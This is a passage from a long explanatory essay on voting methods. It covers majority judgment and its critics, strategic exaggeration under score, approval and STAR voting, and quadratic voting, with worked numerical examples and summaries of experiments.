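| 7 | To Reject | Very Good |

Voters 1 to 4 put A one grade above B, and voters 5 to 7 put B at least three grades above A. A wins a majority vote by 4 to 3. If we list each candidate's grades from best to worst, the fourth is Fair for A and Good for B, so majority judgment elects B.

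Now suppose voters 1 to 4 all grade A Good and B Fair, while the other three grade as before. Each of the four still prefers A by one grade, but A's majority grade is now Good and B's is Fair, so A wins. In the original example, voter 2 likes both candidates and voter 4 likes neither, and this disagreement within the majority lets the minority affect the medians. When all members of a majority give the same grades, those grades are the medians. If A's 60 supporters in the 60–40 election all grade alike, A wins however strongly the other 40 feel.

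### Polarised candidates

Balinski and Laraki accept majority rule only when two candidates are polarised, which they define as no voter grading both candidates higher than some other voter does. In Smith's electorate, the 51 grade X higher and Y lower than the 49 do, so X and Y are polarised. Balinski and Laraki introduce the seven-voter example as if it met this definition, but it doesn't, because voter 2 grades both candidates higher than voter 4 does.

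Majority judgment always agrees with a majority vote on polarised pairs, which is why X beats Y in Smith's electorate. Balinski and Laraki prove that, ties aside, it is the only method that does this and also meets versions of May's conditions for ballots with grades. For elections with three or more candidates, they also require that the rankings never form a cycle and that the order of two candidates not depend on who else is running. They assume that the scale has enough grades for voters to separate any two candidates they don't consider equal.

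The proof uses the fact that, under these conditions, a method can depend only on how many times each candidate receives each grade, not on who gave it. We can therefore rearrange the grades among the voters without changing the result. We line up the voters so that A's grades run from best to worst, and hand out B's grades from worst to best. The candidates are now polarised, so the method must give the same result as a majority vote based on the rearranged grades. This determines the method's result for every possible set of grades.

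In the three-grade example, after the rearrangement, 25 voters give A a 2 and B a 0, 10 give A a 2 and B a 1, 25 give both candidates a 1, and 40 give A a 0 and B a 2. B wins this imaginary vote by 40 to 35, with 25 voters indifferent, and also wins under majority judgment. In effect, the method takes a majority vote in an electorate where each candidate receives the same grades but the two camps are as opposed as those grades allow.

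Voters can't gain by lying in a majority vote between two candidates, so they can't under majority judgment either when the candidates are polarised. Balinski and Laraki consider this important because voters are most tempted to exaggerate when they love one candidate and hate the other. They also prove that no other method meeting their conditions has this property.

With other pairs, a voter can still exaggerate, but only in one direction. Suppose A is ahead and a voter prefers B. Raising her grade for B can help only if it is no higher than B's majority grade. In that case her grade for A, which is lower still, is already below A's majority grade, because A's majority grade is at least as high as B's. Lowering it further changes nothing. By the same reasoning, if lowering A would help, raising B would not. Under score voting she could do both, unless she had already used the ends of the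 scale.

Balinski and Laraki admit that completely polarised pairs are rare. In a 2012 French poll, they could match just under half the voters to a polarised pattern for the two main rivals. Majority judgment is also easier to manipulate when it disagrees with majority rule. In the seven-voter example, voters 1 and 2 can elect A by changing their grades for B to "To Reject", which lowers B's majority grade from "Good" to "Poor".

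Balinski and Laraki answer that manipulation can at worst produce the result that majority rule would have. This should reassure people who already trust majority rule, but it offers little to the minority, whose victory depends on the majority grading honestly.

### Does this solve Dahl's problem?

*Majority Measures* claims that majority judgment meets Dahl's requirement that an apathetic majority should not defeat an intense minority. Dahl wanted to let a minority block the majority only in cases of "severe asymmetrical disagreement". He left the phrase undefined, and Balinski and Laraki took it to mean polarisation. But majority judgment always agrees with majority rule when candidates are polarised, so on this reading the minority could never block the majority.

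In their 2017 paper, Balinski and Laraki make the weaker claim that majority judgment is a possible solution to a reformulated version of the problem. Dahl was concerned with how strongly a voter prefers A to B, whereas they have voters grade each candidate, which lets them handle more than two candidates. They also criticise Dahl for not saying how large the minority should be and for overlooking domination. The reformulation makes the problem easier for their method to solve, because the size of the gap between two grades on one ballot no longer matters in itself.

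They also give an example that seems to them typical of what Dahl had in mind. Three voters grade A Excellent and B Poor, while four grade A Fair and B Good. B wins by 4 to 3 under majority rule, and also wins under majority judgment because B's majority grade is Good and A's is Fair. If the seven grades are worth from 6 points down to 0, A wins by 23 to 15. B could win on points only if the step from Fair to Good were worth more than three-quarters of the distance from Poor to Excellent. Majority judgment therefore elects the lukewarm majority's candidate in one of the clearest cases of the conflict.

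### What the critics say

Balinski and Laraki count Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, among the critics who object that the method can reject a candidate whom most voters prefer. The economist Jean-François Laslier makes the objection most sharply. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, imagines 101 voters who use marks out of 20:

| Voters | A | B |
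|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A's median is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. Each of those 100 prefers A by at least 9 points, while the remaining voter prefers B by one point.

B's grades don't dominate A's, so Balinski and Laraki's usual defence, that the majority's choice deserves to lose when the other candidate's grades dominate, doesn't apply here. B wins because the one voter who prefers B is the only voter who places the two candidates on opposite sides of the medians. Laslier concludes that majority judgment leads voters to think the strength of their preferences counts, while the median prevents it from counting. If A and B both have a majority grade of Fair, a voter who grades A Excellent and B Good has no effect on which of them wins.

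Laslier also argues that choosing the candidate with the best median grade means satisfying whichever half of the voters is easiest to please and neglecting the other half. Suppose voters are spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with 49% spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right half, and everyone grades candidates by how close they are. Majority rule elects a centrist at about 0.51. Majority judgment elects someone at about 0.75, in the middle of the right-wing camp, because half the voters are within 0.245 of that candidate, while half are within 0.250 of the centrist. The left-wing 49% would do better under majority rule, since their average voter is almost twice as far from the majority judgment winner as from the centrist.

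Balinski and Laraki deny that real voters fit on a line like this. In an approval-ballot experiment during the 2002 French election, which had 16 candidates, 2,587 people cast 813 different ballots. A single left–right line would allow at most 137 different sincere ballots. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust the exact figures in Laslier's example, but a compact camp could still have an advantage in a more complicated electorate.

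Another objection is that extra ballots for a candidate can make that candidate lose. In Laslier's version, nine friends choose between two restaurants. Restaurant A's median grade is Quite Good and B's is Acceptable, so they choose A. Two more friends then arrive and grade A Excellent and B Very Good. A's median is still Quite Good, but B's rises to Good, because the original nine gave B no grades between Good and Acceptable. B now wins, although both newcomers prefer A and A would have won if they had not voted. Theorists call this the no-show paradox. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023), which prefers grades to numerical scores, warns that the paradox might discourage people from voting.

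Balinski and Laraki reply that every method guaranteed to elect the Condorcet winner has the same defect, and that point totals are the only grade-based methods without it. In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* they argue that the paradox is practically impossible in real elections, and they prove that it can't occur with three grades. But three grades would force voters to give some candidates the same grade whenever four or more are running, and the theorem about polarised pairs assumes that voters can always give different grades to candidates they don't consider equal. Balinski and Laraki recommend five to seven grades.

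The wording of the scale also affects the result. Balinski and Laraki prove that, under any method that meets their conditions, merging neighbouring grades can reverse the order of two candidates if neither's grades dominate the other's. They argue that one candidate's grades usually do dominate, as they did for 50 of the 66 pairs of candidates in an experiment in Orsay during the 2007 French election. They would fix the scale in law so that nobody could adjust it to suit a candidate.

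Jack Nagel, a political scientist who commented on Balinski and Laraki's work, had a different worry. He thought a choice of several grades may tempt people to exaggerate even when they know nothing about how others will vote, whereas they have nothing to exaggerate in a two-candidate majority vote. Balinski and Laraki agree that only experience can settle this, but say that voters so far have rarely confined themselves to the top and bottom grades. Critics answer that people risk little by being honest in an experiment.

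Balinski and Laraki therefore cite a 2015 vote with something at stake, in which sixteen members of a council at the Université Paris-Dauphine graded three students A, B or C to award a fellowship. They gave 20 As, 12 Bs and 16 Cs, and only five members used nothing but As and Cs. But these voters were colleagues who would have to work together afterwards, and no party was telling them to give its rival the lowest grade.

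## What happens when voters exaggerate their feelings?

Voters exaggerate when they report a stronger preference than they have in order to move the result. A party would be asking its supporters to do this if it told them to give a rival the lowest grade. In Smith's electorate, Y beats X under score voting by 7401 to 5049 when X's 51 supporters honestly give Y 50. Each supporter who lowers that score to 0 takes 50 points off Y's total. Y still wins by 2 points if 47 of them do so, but X wins by 5049 to 5001 if 48 do.

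Exaggeration can also defeat a majority that cares more. Suppose the 49 voters would honestly give X 80 and Y 99. They prefer Y by only 19 points, while the 51 prefer X by 49 points, and X wins by 8969 to 7401. If at least 20 of the 49 report 0 for X instead, Y wins.

| Ballots | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 49 dislike X, and everybody is honest | 5049 | 7401 | Y |
| The 49 dislike X, and the 51 cut Y to 0 | 5049 | 4851 | X |
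| The 49 quite like X, and everybody is honest | 8969 | 7401 | X |
| The 49 quite like X, but report 0 | 5049 | 7401 | Y |
| Both camps report 0 for the rival | 5049 | 4851 | X |

Y wins in both cases in this table. In one, a minority that can't stand X outweighs a milder majority, as a utilitarian would want. In the other, a minority that would be content with X pretends it can't stand X. The ballots are identical, so nobody counting the scores could tell which had happened.

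Dasgupta and Maskin give two reasons to worry about exaggeration. Distorted ballots keep a voting method from producing the results its designers intended, and voters have to consider how others will vote as well as study the candidates.

### Why strategic voters use the ends of the scale

An X supporter might value X at 99, Y at 50 and Z at 0. Her ballot matters only if two candidates are almost level for first place. An extra point for Y gains her 50 if it makes Y win instead of Z, but loses her 49 if it makes Y win instead of X. Its expected value to her is therefore 50 times the chance that Y and Z tie for first, minus 49 times the chance that X and Y do.

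If that number is negative, she should give Y nothing. If it is positive, she should give Y all 99 points, because one ballot in a large electorate hardly changes the chances of a tie, so the ninety-ninth point helps her as much as the first. A score of 50 is never better than both extremes. The same calculation always gives her favourite 99 and her least favourite 0, so her ballot becomes an approval ballot with 99 in place of a tick.

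In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier turn this reasoning into a theorem about large elections. An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which nobody would gain by voting differently. They prove that every equilibrium under score voting has a counterpart under approval voting with the same likely winners, however many points the scale has. Dhillon and Mertens similarly expected that under relative utilitarianism, except perhaps in very small groups, voters would give every candidate either 0 or 1.

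The theorem assumes that voters care only about who wins, that they agree on how likely each pair of candidates is to tie, and that trailing candidates are much less likely than leading ones to be in a tie. It also assumes that a ballot's chance of deciding a close race is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives the two candidates. The result can fail in small electorates, and Núñez and Laslier construct an example in which a voter's single best ballot uses a middle score. People who vote partly to express their opinions of the candidates may also use middle scores.

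With two candidates, exaggerating can't hurt a voter, whatever the others do, because there is no third candidate to guard against. Suppose the voters in the 60–40 election score A and B from 0 to 10, and the honest gap between the two scores is 5 points for each A supporter and 10 for each B supporter. B wins, because the gaps in B's favor total 400 points and those in A's favor total 300. B's supporters are already using the full scale, but A's supporters can exaggerate their 5-point gaps to 10, and once 21 of them do, A wins. If all of them do, the totals are 600 to 400 for A, the same 60–40 split as in a majority vote. In a two-candidate race, score voting therefore helps a passionate minority only if enough of the lukewarm majority scores honestly.

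### Could another ballot remove the temptation?

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that no ordinary election can completely remove the incentive to vote tactically. His *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) analysed elections as "game forms", which specify what each person may do and which outcome follows from everybody's choices. This definition covers ballots that use ticks, rankings, scores or grades. Gibbard assumed that chance plays no part, that at least three outcomes are possible and that people may have any preferences. Under those assumptions, unless one person dictates the result, a voter's best vote can depend on how others vote.

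Adding a lottery to a voting method can solve this problem, but only under strict conditions. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that honest voting is always best only if the lottery selects among simpler methods, each of which either lets just one voter affect the outcome or can elect only one of two candidates fixed in advance. For example, officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its favourite, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

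Such a lottery could even measure how strongly voters feel without rewarding exaggeration. Officials could draw one voter and offer her either Y for certain or a coin toss between X and Z. If she values X at 99 and Z at 0, the toss is worth 49.5 to her, so she would take Y if she valued it at 50 and the toss if she valued Y at 40. But the offer can't include X for certain, because she would take it whatever she thought of Y. X could therefore lose even if every voter ranked X first. The economist Aanund Hylland proved that if a unanimous favourite must always win, the only method that never rewards lying is to draw a ballot and elect its favourite. B would then have a 40% chance of winning the 60–40 election, however much B's supporters cared.

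Every practical method for three or more candidates therefore rewards some strategic voting, and reformers disagree about which kind does the most harm.

### Can supporting a second choice defeat your first?

FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* judges voting methods by later-no-harm, the criterion that supporting a second choice must never cause a voter's first choice to lose. FairVote, an American organisation, campaigns for instant runoff, which meets the criterion because a ballot counts for its second choice only after its first has been eliminated. Score voting, approval voting and the Borda count fail it.

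In Smith's electorate, the 51 follow the ballot's instructions and honestly give Y a 50, which elects Y instead of X. FairVote expects well-informed voters to notice this danger and support only their favourite, which gives them an advantage over people who trust the instructions. It cites the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman, who ranked approval voting last of 25 methods for resistance to strategy, and James Green-Armytage, who found that methods that fail later-no-harm are the most vulnerable.

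The Center for Election Science, which advocates approval voting, argues the other side in *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*. It agrees with Smith that a majority can always elect its favourite by supporting nobody else. If members of the majority choose to support a rival too, the centre infers that they are almost indifferent between the two, so their favourite's loss is hardly a catastrophe.

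The first part of this reply is true, but a narrow majority succeeds only if nearly all its members exaggerate. Under score voting, X loses if four of the 51 leave Y at 50 while the rest cut Y to 0. Under approval voting, X wins outright only if at most one of the 51 also approves Y. A majority of 60 has more room, since A would still win if up to 19 of its members also approved B.

The inference that voters who hold back are indifferent is weaker, and it is wrong about the 51, who rate X 49 points above Y. When the 49 lie about X, the majority loses despite having the stronger preference. A voter who leaves Y at 50 may have only mild feelings, or may have rated Y honestly without realising that others would exaggerate. Holding back is evidence of mild feelings only among voters who understand that it weakens their vote.

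*Later no harm*, on Smith's range-voting website, attacks the criterion itself. It argues that if many of Joe's supporters also like Mary, that is a reason to elect her, and a method that ignores their second choices discards this information. It also argues that a tactical voter should approve every candidate she values above the expected value of the winner, rather than usually approving just one. If our X supporter gives X a 45% chance, Y 45% and Z 10%, the expected value of the winner is about 67 to her, so she should withhold support from Y. If she gives X only 20% and the other two 40% each, it is about 40, and she should support Y fully. FairVote's advice is therefore right when a voter's top two candidates are the main contenders, but wrong when her favourite is trailing.

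Honest voters are still at some disadvantage under score voting. In the website's own trials, honest scores stretched to reach both ends of the scale were at least two-thirds as effective as the best strategy. Strategic voters could therefore have the advantage FairVote describes, but it is smaller than "unworkable" suggests.

Rated ballots do have the advantage that giving your favourite the top score can never hurt you. Ranked ballots don't guarantee this. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, instant runoff elected the Progressive Bob Kiss, although voters preferred the Democrat Andy Montroll to him by 54% to 46%. About 17% of voters liked the Republican Kurt Wright best and Kiss least. By ranking Montroll first instead of Wright, they could have elected Montroll rather than Kiss.

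*Later no harm* proves that a score voter who knew all the other ballots would never need to reverse her preferences in this way. She would find the best candidate she could elect, give the maximum score to that candidate and anyone she likes more, and give 0 to the rest. She would exaggerate some differences and hide others without reversing any. The proof doesn't extend to voters who are unsure how others will vote.

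Sightline Institute's *Don't Let this 'Voting Theorist' Curb Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017) reworks the Burlington ballots to show how strategic voting could affect the result under other methods. Sightline is a think tank that favours instant runoff. The scores below are its assumptions about how people would have voted.

| Method | Assumed behaviour | Montroll | Kiss | Wright | Winner |
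|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Voters approve everyone they ranked | 6,589 | 5,694 | 5,380 | Montroll |
| Approval | Voters approve only their favourite of the three | 2,045 | 2,585 | 2,945 | Wright |
| Score | 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, in order of ranking | 41,020 | 37,515 | 37,504 | Montroll |

Wright also wins under score voting if second and third choices get 4 and 3 points instead of 6 and 4. He would have lost to either rival head to head, so this is the worst possible result by majority standards. But it requires voters to keep withholding support from their second choices even when doing so hurts them. If polls had shown Wright ahead, Kiss's supporters would have had good reason to approve Montroll too. Sightline Institute supports its assumption with student and professional elections in which most voters approved a single candidate, though those voters may have had little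 reason to approve more.

### Two allies who each want the other to compromise

The hardest case for both sides is a majority with no common favourite. Suppose 28 voters favour P and 27 favour Q. Each group likes the other's candidate nearly as much as its own and strongly dislikes R, whom the other 45 voters support. The table shows the approval totals.

| | Q's supporters also approve P | Q's supporters approve only Q |
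|---|---|---|
| **P's supporters also approve Q** | P 55, Q 55, R 45: P and Q tie | P 28, Q 55, R 45: Q wins |
| **P's supporters approve only P** | P 55, Q 27, R 45: P wins | P 28, Q 27, R 45: R wins |

FairVote is right that a group can gain by withholding support, but only if the other group doesn't do the same. Each group does best if it holds out while the other compromises, and both get their worst result if both hold out. The Center for Election Science's reply doesn't help here, because the 55 must first agree on whom to elect. Their refusal to compromise wouldn't show that they cared little about R.

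Score voting lets the groups compromise partially, but small changes in their scores can still make both lose. On a ten-point scale, if each group gives the other's candidate 7, P has 469 points, Q has 466 and R has 450. Q's supporters could make Q win by lowering P's score to 6. But if P's supporters also lower Q's score to 6, P has 442, Q has 438 and R wins with 450.

Polls could solve the problem if one ally were clearly ahead, since supporters of the weaker one would have little to lose by compromising. The outcome also depends on why the majority is divided. *One Person, Many Votes* (2008) models a divided majority under approval voting. If its members want the same things but have different information about the candidates, the model has a single equilibrium, and the result is the same as if they had shared their information and agreed on a candidate. This still holds if some members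 are committed to one candidate whatever the information, as long as there aren't too many of them. In the example, all 55 are committed to one ally or the other, so this finding offers little reassurance.

Instant runoff handles the example well. Q has the fewest first choices and drops out, and P then beats R by 55 to 45. Q's supporters did not hurt Q by ranking P second. However, the candidate who drops out may be the one who would have beaten each of the others one on one, as happened in Burlington.

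### STAR's runoff

STAR voting is designed to keep the information in a rated ballot while giving voters less reason to distort it. Its inventors added a runoff to correct the distortion caused by people who support only one candidate or use only the ends of the scale, according to *Score voting*, an encyclopedia entry.

A voter who gives both finalists the same score has no say in the runoff, so a strategic voter has a reason to score her second choice above her last. The runoff also reduces the reward for exaggerating a gap, because a one-star gap between the finalists counts as much there as a five-star gap.

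The final stops the lie that defeated the majority in Smith's electorate. Suppose the 49 think X deserves four stars but give X none. X still gets 255 stars from the 51, reaches the final against Y, and wins it by 51 to 49. To elect Y, the 49 would have to keep X out of the final by giving five stars to Z, a candidate they don't want. Z would then have only 245 stars, so X would still reach the final. But if each of the 51 had also given Z a single star, Z would have 296, X would be out, and Y would beat Z in the final.

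The runoff also reduces the allies' problem. If P's and Q's supporters give each other's candidate just one star, R leads with 225 stars to P's 167 and Q's 163, but P beats R in the runoff by 55 to 45. Q's supporters still have a reason to withhold that star, because if they alone do so, Q takes P's place in the runoff and wins. If both groups withhold it, P reaches the runoff, but Q's supporters have recorded no preference between P and R, so R wins by 45 to 28.

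In return, STAR gives up helping passionate minorities in the final, even when their feelings are real, which is why Y loses Smith's original election under STAR. With only two candidates, STAR is majority rule. STAR also loses score voting's guarantee that a voter can safely give a favourite top marks. Sightline Institute notes that Burlington's Republicans could have used the same tactic under STAR as under instant runoff, scoring Montroll high and Wright low to get Montroll into the final.

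The Equal Vote Coalition argues that such tricks are too risky to be worth trying. Its *Strategic STAR Voting?* reports simulations by Jameson Quinn, a co-author of the STAR article, in which a strategic vote under STAR helped the voter about as often as it backfired. Under instant runoff, it helped about three times as often as it backfired. These ratios depend on how the simulated voters behave, and they don't show how often either outcome occurred or how much it mattered. The coalition doesn't defend score voting on this point, and its *Gaming the Vote* groups score voting with instant runoff as methods whose incentives lead voters away from the behaviour that would produce their best results.

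### Can strategic votes carry information?

*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) argues that strategic voting can reveal as well as hide how strongly voters feel, even on ballots that have no place to record it.

Suppose a tie between X and Y is twenty times as likely as one between Y and Z. A voter who values X, Y and Z at 99, 50 and 0 should give Y nothing. A voter who values Y at 95 instead loses only 4 if Y beats X and gains 95 if Y beats Z. Even multiplied by twenty, her loss is smaller than her gain, so she should give Y full support. Each ballot uses only the ends of the scale, but the share of ballots that support Y depends on how much people like Y.

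Lehtinen simulated elections among three candidates with 2,001 voters, running 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. In some, each voter received a slightly inaccurate, poll-like estimate of the candidates' support and approved a second candidate only if that improved the expected result. In others, voters ignored the polls and approved every candidate they valued above their average for the three. Approval voting usually elected the utilitarian winner in both cases. Plurality voting elected the utilitarian winner significantly more often when voters were strategic.

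In one set of elections, voters who ranked x second liked x much more than voters who ranked y second liked y. About 87% of the first group also approved x, while 12% of the second group also approved y. Widely liked candidates gained many extra votes and strongly opposed ones gained few, which Lehtinen calls "counterbalancing".

Lehtinen's simulations also show where the effect breaks down. When he gave voters information about how strongly others felt, approval voting elected the utilitarian winner less often. Supporters of a candidate with no chance all switched to their second choice, whether they liked that candidate a lot or a little, so their votes no longer reflected how strongly they felt. And when voters were extremely confident in their polls, many concluded that they couldn't affect the result and approved only their favourite, so the results matched those of honest plurality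 voting. Lehtinen considers this degree of confidence unrealistic, since ordinary polls would justify about fifteen times as much uncertainty.

Under many methods, the benefit can also shrink or turn into a loss when only some groups vote strategically, as happens when only the 49 in Smith's electorate exaggerate. A close two-way race also limits counterbalancing. In the example above, where an X–Y tie is twenty times as likely as a Y–Z tie, only voters who value Y at more than about 94 would support both X and Y.

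### Strategic voting in the laboratory

Theorists can calculate the best vote, but real voters may not find it. Laboratory experiments test this by paying people according to who wins, so researchers know what each participant should want.

*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010) compared four voting methods. The theory of rational voting predicted individual votes very well in approval and one-round elections, where the calculations are fairly easy. It did poorly in two-round elections, where voters relied on simple rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote, which works like instant runoff when there is one winner, voters voted honestly.

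This supports the view that ranked ballots encourage honest voting because they make strategic voting difficult. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested that view in an experiment on instant runoff and found only partial support for it. The method's complexity prevented people from voting strategically, but they tended to follow a rule of thumb instead of voting honestly.

The experiments most relevant to intensity are in *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022). The 5,820 participants voted by plurality, approval or the Borda count in electorates of 6, 30 and 1,200 people. Everybody could see a table of what each type of voter would earn from each option. Participants got no feedback between elections, and the researchers paid them for one election chosen at random.

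In one design, the electorate had three equal groups, and each group had an option that paid it 95 and paid the others 45 or 55. There were also two compromises, one that paid every voter 65 and one that paid the three groups 62, 58 and 90, a larger total (210 against 195). The choice between the compromises set a lukewarm majority, the two-thirds of voters who would earn 3 or 7 more from the equal split, against a passionate minority, the third who would earn 25 more from the unequal one.

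Plurality often elected options that favoured a single group, while approval voting and the Borda count concentrated support on the compromises. Approval voting favoured the compromise with the larger total when it benefited a majority, but shifted towards the equal split when only a minority benefited, as in the 62, 58 and 90 design. Extra votes helped broadly acceptable options, as Lehtinen would predict, but didn't get the passionate third what it wanted.

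Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found that a large share of votes were strategic in all three experiments, yet the compromises won more often than would be expected if everyone had voted honestly. Strategy may not be the only reason, because some people who voted for the equal split may have valued fairness above their own payment. Money is also only a rough measure of how much an outcome matters to someone.

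The critics' objection that people risk little by being honest in an experiment applies here too. *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments* (2023) tested it with a representative sample of 1,240 Dutch voters by giving the winning party a real donation to its campaign funds. The donation didn't change how people voted, and smaller and centrist parties did better under approval voting than under plurality. But a donation is a much smaller prize than control of a government, and no party was advising these voters on how to use their ballots.

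None of these experiments used a score or STAR ballot. They show when people support a second candidate, but not how many would give a 0 to a candidate they honestly rate 80.

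## Can voters be charged for claiming to care more?

A voter can score a rival 0 instead of an honest 80 without penalty. Some economists have therefore proposed charging voters for claiming strong preferences, so that people who care only a little have a reason not to exaggerate.

William Vickrey described one such scheme in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves refined it in the early 1970s. Each voter reports how much money a victory would be worth to them, and the side with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changes the result pays the net loss this causes the other voters. Suppose a unit in the 60–40 election is worth $100, so that each A supporter would gain $100 from A's victory and each B supporter $200 from B's. Honest reports total $6,000 for A and $8,000 for B. One A supporter could reverse the result by claiming slightly more than $2,100, but she would owe $2,100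 for a victory worth $100 to her.

Two A supporters acting together could reverse the result without paying anything. If each claims $100,000, A wins even if one claim is ignored, so neither voter changed the result and neither pays. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) lists this weakness among the reasons the scheme has had little practical use, and proposes a simpler one.

### A price that rises with every vote

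Quadratic voting uses the same formula as the survey by Cavaillé and her co-authors, in which v votes cost v squared, but people pay in money and can buy fractions of a vote. The side with more votes wins, and organisers share each voter's payment among the other voters. Steven Lalley, a statistician, and Glen Weyl, an economist, developed the method for choices between two options. Aanund Hylland, who proved the theorem about lotteries and honest voting, had suggested a related scheme with Richard Zeckhauser in 1980.

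Let u be a voter's stake, meaning how much money it is worth to them for their side to win. Let p be the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying v votes adds p × u × v to the voter's expected gain and costs v², so the voter chooses v to maximize p × u × v − v². At v votes, buying slightly more adds p × u per vote to the expected gain and costs 2v per vote. The voter therefore keeps buying until 2v = p × u, which gives v = p × u / 2. Someone with twice the stake buys twice as many votes.

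If p is 1% in the 60–40 election, each A supporter buys half a vote for 25 cents and each B supporter buys one vote for $1. A gets 30 votes and B gets 40, so B wins. The vote totals are in the same ratio as the two groups' total gains of 60 and 80 units.

Exaggerating now costs a voter more than she gains from it. An A supporter who buys a whole vote, as if she cared as much as a B supporter, pays 75 cents more than before for an extra half-vote that is worth only 50 cents to her.

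A flat price per vote wouldn't work because people wouldn't buy votes in proportion to how much they care. The Big Questions blog post *Quadratic Voting* (2018) gives an example in which a vote is worth $2 to one person and $4 to another. At $3 per vote, the first person will buy none and the second may buy many, although the second cares only twice as much.

Lalley and Weyl also consider other prices, such as v to the power of 1.5 or 3. The table applies their formula to the 60–40 election and to a second election where only 20 people support B. It counts votes in multiples of the number one A supporter buys.

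| Price of v votes | Votes bought with double the stake | 60 for A, 40 for B (total gains 60 and 80) | 60 for A, 20 for B (total gains 60 and 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power of 1.5 | 4 times as many | B wins, 160 to 60 | B wins, 80 to 60 |
| v squared | 2 times as many | B wins, 80 to 60 | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| v cubed | 1.4 times as many | A wins, 60 to 57 | A wins, 60 to 28 |

Only the middle row picks the utilitarian winner in both elections. As the price gets closer to flat, small differences in feeling produce very large differences in votes, until the voter who cares most decides alone. As it gets steeper, everyone ends up buying about one vote, which amounts to majority rule. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price picks the side with the larger total for every possible set of stakes, provided all voters agree on p.

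### When voters work out their own chances

Voters don't all have the same chance of changing the result, because someone who buys many votes affects the race more than someone who buys a few. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, therefore let each voter calculate p, given how everybody else behaves. They assume that voters' stakes are drawn independently from the same distribution, that everybody knows this distribution, and that voters care only about their expected gains in money. Under these assumptions, the welfare lost through wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, usually in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

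Almost everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to their stakes, but when one side has the larger total stake, an opponent with an extreme stake occasionally buys enough votes to reverse the result. If the favored side had an enormous lead in votes, its supporters would see no point in buying any, and the lead would disappear. If it had a tiny lead, many opponents could each afford to overturn it. The lead therefore settles where only the most determined possible opponent would be tempted. If that person would pay $10,000 to reverse the result, enough to buy 100 votes, the lead stays near 100 whether the city has ten thousand voters or ten million. The chance that such a person exists and buys the election also falls in proportion to 1/N.

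Weyl and a co-author used computer calculations to estimate the losses in smaller electorates. Quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percentage points of the possible welfare, while majority voting could lose nearly all of it. In laboratory experiments, people bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. In 2018, Lalley and Weyl still called political uses speculative and advised against them until there had been more experiments on a smaller scale.

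### More than two candidates

With three or more candidates, having voters buy votes brings back the old problem of wasted votes. If everybody expects X and Y to be the main contenders, even people who like Z best buy votes for X or Y, because a vote for Z seems wasted. This makes the expectation come true, and Z can lose despite having the highest total utility.

Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, solve this by also letting people buy votes against candidates. Each voter pays in proportion to the square of the number of votes they cast for or against each candidate, and the organisers share that payment among the other voters. A lottery chooses the winner, strongly favouring candidates with more net votes. In a two-way race, a candidate who leads by one vote has a 73% chance of winning, and one who leads by five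 has more than a 99% chance.

Eguia and colleagues prove that in a large group the utilitarian winner is almost certain to win and each person's payment shrinks towards zero. Suppose X has the highest average utility, followed by Y and then Z. Voters as a whole gain from keeping Z out, so Z's net vote total is negative. Once Z is out of contention, the same reasoning applies to Y. Voters can't get stuck with the wrong pair of front-runners, because they can vote against those front-runners.

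In one example, 300 voters choose between three options. One group values them at 3, 2 and 0, and the other at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option has the highest total whenever each group has between 101 and 199 members. Plurality never elects it if people vote honestly, since it is nobody's favourite. When the groups are almost equal, the quadratic method elects it more than 96% of the time.

The theorem assumes that people's preferences don't depend on one another's and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. It may fail in small groups. Eguia and colleagues do not recommend the method as the main way for democracies to choose between ideologies, and think it suits large groups of firms or shareholders better.

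### Misjudged chances, conspiracies and false names

Quadratic voting works only if errors about p are unrelated to which side people support. Suppose A's 60 supporters believe each vote has a 2% chance of changing the result, while B's supporters correctly say 1%. Each A supporter then buys a whole vote, and A wins 60 to 40.

In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015), Weyl expects this kind of error even among sensible voters. When nobody knows exactly how opinion is divided, your own view is a small piece of evidence about everybody else's. People who oppose the favourite therefore tend to think the race is closer than its supporters do, so they buy more votes. In Weyl's examples, the resulting loss never exceeds 5%, on a scale where always choosing the better side gives a loss of 0% and tossing a coin gives 50%. In an example based on California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, he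 estimates a loss of 4% for quadratic voting and 47% for majority voting. He used approximations instead of full proofs for these results, and says he is about 90% confident in some claims and 75% in others.

Random errors can matter more. Weyl's formula implies that quadratic voting loses about 15% if the two sides have almost equal total stakes and voters' errors vary by as much as their average estimate of p. Majority voting loses about 10% in the same situation if stakes follow a bell curve.

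Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that people in large elections would buy votes as the theory predicts. One vote almost never changes the result, so whatever leads people to vote anyway probably also affects how many votes they buy. If a vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result, a voter with a $100 stake should buy one two-thousandth of a vote. Someone who spends a dollar to make a statement buys a whole vote, two thousand times as much. Weyl models people who enjoy expressing themselves and finds that quadratic voting can still work well, sometimes better than with purely calculating voters. But he assumes that the pleasure of buying a vote grows with the voter's stake. If it depends on temperament instead, the number of votes people buy will reflect their temperament rather than their stake.

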